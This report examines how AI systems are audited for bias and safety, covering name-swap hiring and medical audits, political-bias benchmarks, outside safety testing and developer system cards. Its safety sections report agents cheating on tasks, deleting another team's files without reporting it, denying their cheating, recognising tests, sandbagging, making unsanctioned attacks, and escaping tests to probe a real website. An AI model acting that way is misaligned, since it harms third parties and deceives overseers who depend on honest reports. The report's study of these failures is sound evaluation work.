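If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. A developer could equalize the false positive rates only by giving up predictive parity or equal false negative rates. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores, and adds that calibrated scores cannot have equal averages across groups when base rates differ. A hiring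 system with well-calibrated scores can therefore fail the four-fifths rule, and changing it to pass may make its scores less well calibrated.

The effect of a flaw in ProPublica's data depends on the measure used. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in the data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake distorts the share of flagged people who reoffend, which Northpointe relied on, but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica used.

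A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, which measure crime only indirectly. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates comes from bias, and COMPAS could be perfectly calibrated to those biased rates, a problem no formula can resolve. A vendor that says its system "is fair" must at least say by which measure, and a buyer should ask for the system's results on the others, since the vendor was free to pick one that the system passed.

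### Language models in hiring and lending

Outcome studies of language models are hard to do from outside, so most audits of these models are paired tests. The largest recent one in hiring is by Gao and colleagues. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each, asking a yes-or-no question about whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview.

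Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers provide evidence of bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White candidate in 953 and the Black candidate in 443, an advantage of 2.12 percentage points for White names. The 13 later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. The largest gender gap was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

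Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models, probably caused by changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text. But the older generation consists of only one model, so it is safer to say that the direction of bias depends on the model, and that recent models no longer reliably favour White men. A buyer should still find out which model a product uses, because vendors sometimes keep an old or small one to save money.

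The other methods in this section can miss gaps of this size. At a selection rate of 20%, an outcome study would need more than 5,000 applicants in each group to detect a gap of 2.12 points reliably, and the system would pass the four-fifths rule. With the same gap, it would fail only if the favoured group's selection rate were below about 10.6%. A vendor that screens millions of people could be turning away tens of thousands because of their names.

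In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested how much such findings depend on the way auditors ask. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, consumer loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, again changing only the names. The models scored some applications from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no on others, and ranked others in groups of four. An earlier study of charity appeals had found that models favoured minority applicants when scoring them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

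Vohra and Ravikiran did not find that reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons between White applicants and other groups, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. (At the usual threshold, about one comparison in 20 looks significant by chance.) In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White applicants, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. On the 1-to-5 scale, Black names had a slight advantage of 0.047 points in hiring, which was not statistically significant after the correction.

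A finding of no bias is informative only if the audit could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested theirs by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. Their analysis recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10 or less. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the earlier study in hiring, but not in lending or triage, so their finding of no bias is not equally strong evidence in all three fields.

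The order of the list had at least as large an effect as any name. Candidates listed first in the prompt gained about a tenth of a place. A careful auditor shuffles the order, but a product might not. If it listed applicants alphabetically, it would favor people with surnames early in the alphabet, which are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

The models could also detect an obvious test. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time, and 89% of the time they described the request, unprompted, as a check for fairness or bias. The ties may be the correct response to otherwise identical text rather than a reaction to being tested, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. When Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of varying quality so that no single request looked like a test,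 the models described a request as a test only 2% of the time.

### Language models in medicine

American doctors give Black patients less pain treatment than White patients, and models trained on medical text could have learned to do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed, for example, in whether the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration read case descriptions in which the patient was Black, White, Hispanic or Asian and male or female, then rated the pain and made a decision about opioids. Some descriptions stated race and sex, and others only implied them through a name.

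None of the 1,386 comparisons across the 24 configurations was statistically significant after correction. Differences in rated pain were reliably smaller than one point on a scale of 0 to 10. The opioid results are much less reassuring. In the first of the two studies, with four models and six cases, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, which would be serious. Young and Matthews therefore report that they detected no difference in opioid decisions, without claiming to have proved that there is none. No clinician reviewed the six cases, although the second study added 50 that clinicians had written.

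Young and Matthews review several other medical audits that reported large effects. In one, accuracy on medical exam questions differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups across 12 models. In another, adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of answers. In their own earlier study, swapping the patient's sex changed 9.9% to 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model.

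Some of this is noise, because language models often change their answers when exactly the same question is repeated, even at settings meant to prevent it. One study of clinical decisions found that this happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeats, depending on the model. If a model changes 10% of its answers when the patient becomes a woman, it may have changed just as many with no change to the patient. The 43.8% is harder to explain as noise. So is the 19-point accuracy gap, because random changes would mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions. The evidence on pain is therefore fairly encouraging, but it doesn't justify the same conclusion about medicine in general.

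The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity did. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's responses and 93% of another's. A hospital could buy a system that has no racial gap but still overtreats or undertreats nearly everyone.

### Political bias

Political bias is harder to measure because there is no right answer to compare with, and people disagree even about how to define it. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measure in late 2025.

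OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 American topics, each phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying it;
- giving a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side only;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

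The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower (better) than their predecessors. They stayed close to neutral on mildly worded questions but were less neutral on emotional ones, especially strongly liberal ones. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. The total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. The estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of political answers if one response in 100 were about politics, and in up to 10% if one in 1,000 were.

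Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as for essays defending Democratic health policy and Republican health policy, to test whether a model helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic released the test so that others could run it, and it was open about the test's weaknesses. Claude ran with its system prompt, which Anthropic had recently updated to encourage even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. This might explain some of Claude's lead over GPT-5. The grader was also a Claude model. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in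 Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was pleasant and neutral but avoided the request.

Outside tests have mostly found that models lean left. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers, though instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant in many of them. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that most, with the exception of Grok, had changed little as politics in Washington shifted.

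In the most widely discussed test, published in *The Washington Post* as *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen of the Stanford study's questions to several models and marked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. Even Arya, a model from the right-wing site Gab, gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results.

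Schaul had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and removed its restrictions one at a time.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the *Post* reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
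| Repeated without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer other countries for their resources. Most Republicans would say no, so the same answer from a model is not a sign of left-wing bias. The instruction "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter, possibly because the word "essay" led models to argue for one side, though that effect was within the margin of error.

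The *Post*'s headline figure therefore depends heavily on its instructions, but some of the bias remains without them. When the post's author applied a stricter standard to the final set of answers, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. A model can present both sides and still favor one, which a count of one-sided answers doesn't measure. AI graders also produced the stricter scores, and the author spot-checked them.

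An earlier result was also fragile. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes a 2023 paper that reported a liberal bias in ChatGPT. When a critic reversed the order in which the model considered the average Democrat and the average Republican, its answers agreed with Republicans most of the time. A result that reverses when the questions are reordered is very weak evidence of bias. Recent tests have found a leftward lean under several different methods, though its size varied with the method.

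### From a bare model to a product

Most of the language-model audits above tested models through an API, with prompts the researchers wrote. A résumé-screening product adds its own prompt, software that extracts text from the application, a list of job requirements and a cut-off score. Any of these could create a bias or hide one the model has. Wang and colleagues, as described earlier, found that even the ranking of two models on a stereotype test could reverse between the API and the chat window.

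Results also depend on how a test signals group membership. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways, so conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias depended on the cue. Names also suggest social class. With only one name per group, an auditor cannot tell whether a model is responding to race or to something specific to that name. Other research has found that models made racist decisions when the only cue was dialect, which a test based on names would miss.

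Some changes of setting have no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran found that neither rewording the instructions nor having the model submit its decision as a software command made a difference. The rewording at first seemed to move the Black–White gap by 0.32 points on their scale, but they then noticed that the Black and White names in that part of the experiment had been attached to different applications. Once they corrected for this, the effect fell to 0.01. Paired tests are meant to prevent this error, and an auditor with less data or patience might have published the first result.

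Still, a test of a bare model is useful to a buyer, particularly when the result is bad. If a model favours one group across many prompts and names, a vendor that builds on it should have to show that its product doesn't. A good result is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the prompts and formats that the auditor tried. Vohra and Ravikiran say that their findings don't certify any deployed system as fair.

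The city's personnel office could get better evidence by running its own tests of the product. During a trial period, it could submit paired applications for its own vacancies, using several names for each group. It could also submit some applications twice without changes to see how often the score changes anyway. If the software ranks applicants against each other, the office should shuffle their order and vary their quality. The tests take days of work and require no cooperation from the vendor beyond a trial account, though the vendor's contract may forbid them.

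Detecting bias that works through employment gaps, foreign transcripts or postcodes would still require an outcome study using the records of thousands of real applicants. Vendors have those records, but outsiders mostly don't unless a court orders their release. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

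## Independent safety tests

Outsiders can test for dangerous behaviour much as they test for bias, by giving a system their own inputs and recording what it does. However, they tend to need more help from the developer. Anyone can change the name on a résumé to test for bias, but testing whether a model would attack a computer network may require an unreleased version with its safety filters switched off.

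### Who tests, and how a test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-profits such as METR and Transluce do similar work. University researchers mostly test what any customer can buy, as Kirgis and colleagues did with ChatGPT. Security firms such as Gray Swan and Dreadnode publish tests of models and also sell their services.

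These organisations concentrate on the most capable general-purpose models. The city's personnel office is unlikely to find an outside safety test of its résumé screener, though it may find a test of the model the vendor built it on.

A tester needs only an account to test a model that is already sold to the public. To test an unreleased model, the tester must first ask the developer for access or be invited, and the two must agree on what the tester may see and publish. The tester then writes tasks, runs the model on them many times, and checks the transcripts for misbehaviour and for faults in the test itself. The developer often sees the findings before the public does.

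Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside a hacking exercise when told only to complete the exercise. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the results. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its target indirectly, by tampering with software the target relies on. AISI turned off the filters that normally block hacking and had other AI models simulate everything the model interacted with, so no action could reach a real computer. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Customers get the model with its filters on, so the result probably overstates what the product would do and is better evidence of what could happen if the filters failed.

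### What each level of access allows

| Access | What a tester can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat product | How the product treats an ordinary user | Whether the model or a filter produced a refusal |
| API | How often the model fails on thousands of controlled tasks | How the chat product behaves |
| Unreleased model, filters off | What the model attempts when nothing blocks it | How often real use would lead to the same behaviour |
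| Full written reasoning | Whether the model considered a rule before breaking it | Anything the model did not write down |
| Model internals | Signs of abilities or aims that the model does not display | How the developer trained, used and supervised the model |
| Training records, staff and internal tools | When a behaviour first appeared and how the company responded | Whatever the company does not record or share |

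AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines five models that broke the rules of hacking exercises. For three of them, AISI could read the model's written reasoning to check whether it had considered the rules first. It could not do this for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Even with access, there may be little to read. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets the length of its own reasoning, rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules.

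Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before customers see it, and the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, therefore wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with the same access as employees. Apollo is working to become one, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument about timing is sound regardless, because outsiders cannot find problems in a model before they receive it.

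Frontier companies committed to giving evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators use this access to verify or disprove specific safety claims and then report publicly. If a developer claims to monitor every agent its staff use, an embedded evaluator could search for unmonitored ones, while someone with only API access would have to take the developer's word. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

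### The industry's account

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are leading AI developers. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three purposes for outside tests:

- *Confirmation* checks the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing their design, or examining whether the results justify its conclusions.
- *Robustness* assessments apply methods that the outsider chose, including attempts to get past the safeguards.
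- *Supplementation* lends the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for instance in biology.

Tests done for these three purposes provide very different evidence about a model. Repeating a developer's test can reveal a scoring error, but if the test was badly chosen, repeating it will produce the same misleading result. A review of the test's design might catch the bad choice but miss a mistake in the code. A tester hired to supplement the company's staff may not be checking any claim at all. "Third-party testing" in a press release could refer to any of these, so readers need to find out which one took place.

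The Forum says outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it, which is reasonable, since internal teams know their systems best. Under its account, developers also decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. The Forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for models far from a dangerous level of ability, but a developer usually judges that distance from its own tests. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer will also choose a lighter outside check than the model needs.

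### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks. One measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look finished without doing it properly. Faisal (2026) describes the design in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each agent works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and other environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it. The published rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios.

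| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, the order of the best models is uncertain. The 95% range for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Repeating a scenario narrows the range less than adding a new one would, because the repeats aren't independent. But the gap between 4% and 63% is far too large to be noise. Google's models span most of the table, so a buyer should look up the exact model and not rely on the developer's name.

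Rankings also change with the hazard. On *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest. A low success rate per attempt can still be worrying if people can keep trying. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical weapons misuse at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

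Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to developers. It is also preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker.

AISI's July 2026 study of cheating used hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a simulated system, within stated limits, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted any shortcut outside those limits as cheating, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that ran the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude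 Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates would be about three standard errors.

An AI monitor read the transcripts and flagged cheating. AISI compared the monitor's verdicts with examples that people had found by hand, and treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. When asked, the agents did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. An employer that lets an agent report on its own work should expect the same problem.

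AISI's figures and Gray Swan's aren't directly comparable. AISI tested older models, and its hacking exercise rewards an agent for getting around barriers, which gives the agent more reason to break rules than most office work does. GPT-6 Astra made more unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors in AISI's September simulation, yet its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, or the two tests may bring out different behaviour. Running both versions through both tests would help distinguish these explanations.

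Cheating can also spoil tests of ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so they legitimately solved only 26.1% of the tasks. Earlier audits of a popular hacking benchmark had found far less cheating. One by the National Institute of Standards and Technology found it in 0.3% of logs. Part of the difference arises because the rate per log includes failed runs, while the 37.1% covers only passes.

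Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure, and they cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when warned. The cheating rate therefore depends partly on the instructions, and a buyer who gives vague instructions should not expect the lower figure.

### When a model recognises a test

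Developers and outside testers have found that recent models often recognise when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. Models recognised Vohra and Ravikiran's plainest bias tests as checks for fairness. A model may also *sandbag*, or perform below its real ability during a test. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that this could lead to wrong safety assessments.

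If a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, a measured failure rate of 1% would mean a rate of 5% in real use. The arithmetic is the same as for under-reporting and has the same weakness, because nobody knows with any accuracy what share of tests a model recognises.

This objection usually weakens a bad result less than a good one, but a model that recognizes a simulation might attack a target because it has concluded that nothing there is real. That could have inflated the rates in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, but it can't explain the Hugging Face breach, where the target was a real company.

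### Harms that a model test can miss

A model can do well in every test and still hurt people because of how a company uses it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases in 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Two researchers read each report and assigned it one main cause.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
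|---|---|---|
| Deployment, design or governance | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 14.7% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4.4% |

Near Baltimore, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues blame the detector for the error, but point out that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards for its users could not have protected them.

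The study by Jiao and colleagues shows less than its title implies. They report only counts of incidents, and did not look up how the systems involved had scored on any benchmark. The sample came from press reports and shares their biases. Agreement between the two coders on causes was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about causes provisional.

The study also assigns each incident only the cause closest to the harm, which tends to shift blame from the model to its surroundings. For example, it counts Snapchat's chatbot discussing inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds as a deployment failure, though a tester could have found the problem in an afternoon by opening such an account. Testing therefore need not miss everything in the 58.5%, and much of that figure is a reason to test the finished product with its users in mind. Those tests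 should cover whole conversations, since a chatbot can foster dependence over weeks without giving a single answer that breaks a rule.

### When tests reach real systems

Testers want realistic conditions, which can be dangerous. In one of its own hacking evaluations, AISI gave models access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it, and turned off the developers' filters. On July 28, 2026, its security staff received an alert that data was leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating.

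In October, AI agents targeted Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress, during an outside evaluation of whether models behave as intended. Epoch had no part in the evaluation. The agents probed its live website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they did not reach any private data. Epoch's incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, describes three events involving the company Trajectory Labs.

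Full simulation, as in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, prevents such accidents, but the tester must make the simulation convincing. Internet access makes a test more realistic but puts at risk people who never agreed to take part. An escape is strong evidence that the behaviour can occur outside a simulation. It is also evidence about the tester's precautions, and it gives developers a legitimate reason to be strict about which testers they allow access.

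### Permission to test and publish

A developer can refuse access to an unreleased model, or allow too little time to test it properly. It can also keep some control over the report. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. Because METR disclosed this requirement, readers can at least ask how it affected the report, though they can't tell what the report would have contained without it.

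Testers can also face pressure without any contract. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent testers written by an association of them, the AI Evaluator Forum. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with a tester's hope of being invited back. A tester who depends on early access has a reason to soften a harsh finding, even if nobody at the company asks.

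That argument is about incentives, and Bak-Coleman's example is an invented company, so it doesn't show that any particular report was too lenient. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce rejects funding that comes with editorial control, and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. But disclosing donors doesn't stop testers from hoping for future access. A legal right to test would do more, as would a rule that someone other than the developer chooses the tester.

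### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Testers who work without permission avoid that dependence but take on legal risk. Developers' terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which many safety tests involve. A company can close the tester's account and may be able to sue for breach of contract or under anti-hacking laws, and even a small chance of a lawsuit can put off a doctoral student.

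American law protects some independent testing. Researchers who wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination brought a case in which a federal judge ruled in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the main anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. The department's policy covers research into security flaws, which may not include a chatbot's dangerous medical advice or a hiring model's bias.

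In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise two kinds of *safe harbor*. A legal safe harbor would commit a company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbor would commit it not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and an independent body could help decide who qualifies. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support. Their main argument was that companies otherwise choose their own critics, because only the people they invite can test without risking a lawsuit or suspension.

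Companies' strongest objection is that they cannot easily tell researchers from attackers. Attempts to extract instructions for a weapon look the same in the logs whatever the motive, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Publishing a method for bypassing safeguards may also help attackers before the developer has fixed the flaw. Companies can add that they already run bug bounties and access programmes for researchers they have vetted.

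These objections are better reasons for attaching conditions to protection than for refusing it. Researchers could register a project with a university or other outside body before starting, and give the developer a fixed period to fix dangerous flaws before publishing. Tests for bias or bad medical advice rarely produce anything an attacker could use, so they need fewer restrictions. A programme for vetted researchers is a poor substitute for protection if the company can drop a researcher over an embarrassing result.

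Protection for testers would still have to exclude harm to other people. A developer can promise not to sue over tests of its own model, but it can't waive the rights of an organisation like Epoch AI, whose website the agents probed. Testers who give agents internet access would remain responsible for containing them.

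## What developers report about their own systems

Developers can test their own models without anyone's permission and publish the results in any form they choose, usually a system card. When researchers proposed model cards in 2019, they envisioned a page or two on a model's intended uses, its limits and its accuracy for different groups of people. Frontier developers' cards now often exceed 100 pages, much of it about dangerous abilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's training, the safeguards and monitoring around it, whether it could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and whether it recognised when it was being tested. One Anthropic card has about five pages on bias and integrity, covering political bias, a benchmark of stereotyped answers and election integrity.

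A developer's staff choose the tests, write the model card and decide when to publish it. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' limitations and the outcomes of its risk assessments. Google DeepMind replied that the model had been tested before release, but outsiders could not check this without the results.

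How much a reader can check depends on the kind of statement.

| Statement in a system card | What a reader can do |
|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | Repeat the test, if the card gives the settings and the model is still available |
| Score on the developer's private test | Judge the description of the method |
| Finding by an outside tester | Look for the tester's own report |
| Rate of some behaviour in real use | Very little without the developer's logs |
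| Description of how the developer trained the model | Very little without access to company records |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's assessment of how far the model could speed up AI research. This is Anthropic's summary, so METR's own report would be better evidence of what METR tested and how firmly it agreed.

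A card's date also matters, because developers revise cards after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three rounds of corrections in February 2026. One lowered a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another narrowed a commitment from "all future models" above a certain level of ability to "all future frontier models", which Anthropic said was the wording of its original promise. Publishing corrections is a good sign, but readers who rely on the first version will overstate what Anthropic says it promised.

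### Tracing one claim to its evidence

In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic writes that the model "was slightly more even-handed on political prompts" than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. In the same sentence, Anthropic reports that results on election integrity were slightly lower "but within the margin of error", which gives readers a reason to discount the decline. The summary gives no figure or margin of error for the improvement in even-handedness, so readers cannot tell whether to discount it for the same reason.

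In November 2025, Anthropic published a method for measuring even-handedness, the test described earlier that uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides. A reader would need to check that both models were tested with the same version, grader and system prompt, since changing any of these could produce a slight improvement by itself.

The size of the test also matters. If a model scores about 95% on 1,350 pairs, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so two models' scores would have to differ by about 1.6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. This estimate is rough. Giving both models the same requests reduces the noise, but the pairs cover only 150 topics, and answers on the same topic are probably similar, which increases it.

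The grading also adds uncertainty. The 92% agreement between the Claude grader and GPT-5 makes gross favouritism unlikely, but it is too low to settle whether one Claude model is slightly better than another. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample of only 250 prompts, and could not match the two graders' thresholds exactly because the Claude grader's scores came from the probabilities it gave to possible verdicts, while GPT-5 could only write out a verdict.

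This claim is still easier to check than most, because Anthropic released the test and outsiders can run it on any model still on sale. The claim may well be true, but it concerns how a model handles political requests. The city's personnel office could learn almost nothing from it about how a résumé screener built on Opus 5.5 would treat women or older applicants.

### What developers leave out

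Several research teams have examined how much developers report across many models. The most detailed study of bias reporting is by Reuel and colleagues, who collected the reports that accompanied 186 model releases and 248 sources published later, of which 211 were entirely by third parties. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics, where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

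| Topic | Releases with no evaluation (of 186) | Average score of companies' releases |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 0.97 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 | 0.76 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 | 0.70 |
| Environmental costs | 109 | 0.59 |
| Financial costs | 100 | 0.51 |
| Privacy | 154 | 0.30 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 171 | 0.13 |

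Google's releases averaged 2.0 on bias, OpenAI's 1.5, Anthropic's 1.2 and xAI's 0. Across all topics, developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations.

That last comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because an outside study entered the sample for evaluating one of the seven topics, while a developer's release counted even if it covered none. Among the 61 releases that included an evaluation of bias, the average score works out at about 2.1. So the gap on bias comes more from developers who report nothing than from those who report vaguely.

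Reporting on bias has also declined. The study's quarterly figures, combined by year, average 0.94 for 2022, 0.87 for 2023, 0.58 for 2024 and 0.57 for the first nine months of 2025. However, the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 1.09, the highest quarterly average since early 2023. The mix of developers changed from year to year, which could account for part of the trend, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release.

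Interviews with ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models suggest some reasons. One company representative said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate ("it's something we downplay") and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said that bias depends heavily on context and good tests for it don't exist, and that companies worry more about toxic output because it can damage their reputation. That concern about reputation fits the higher scores for sensitive content. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these reasons are.

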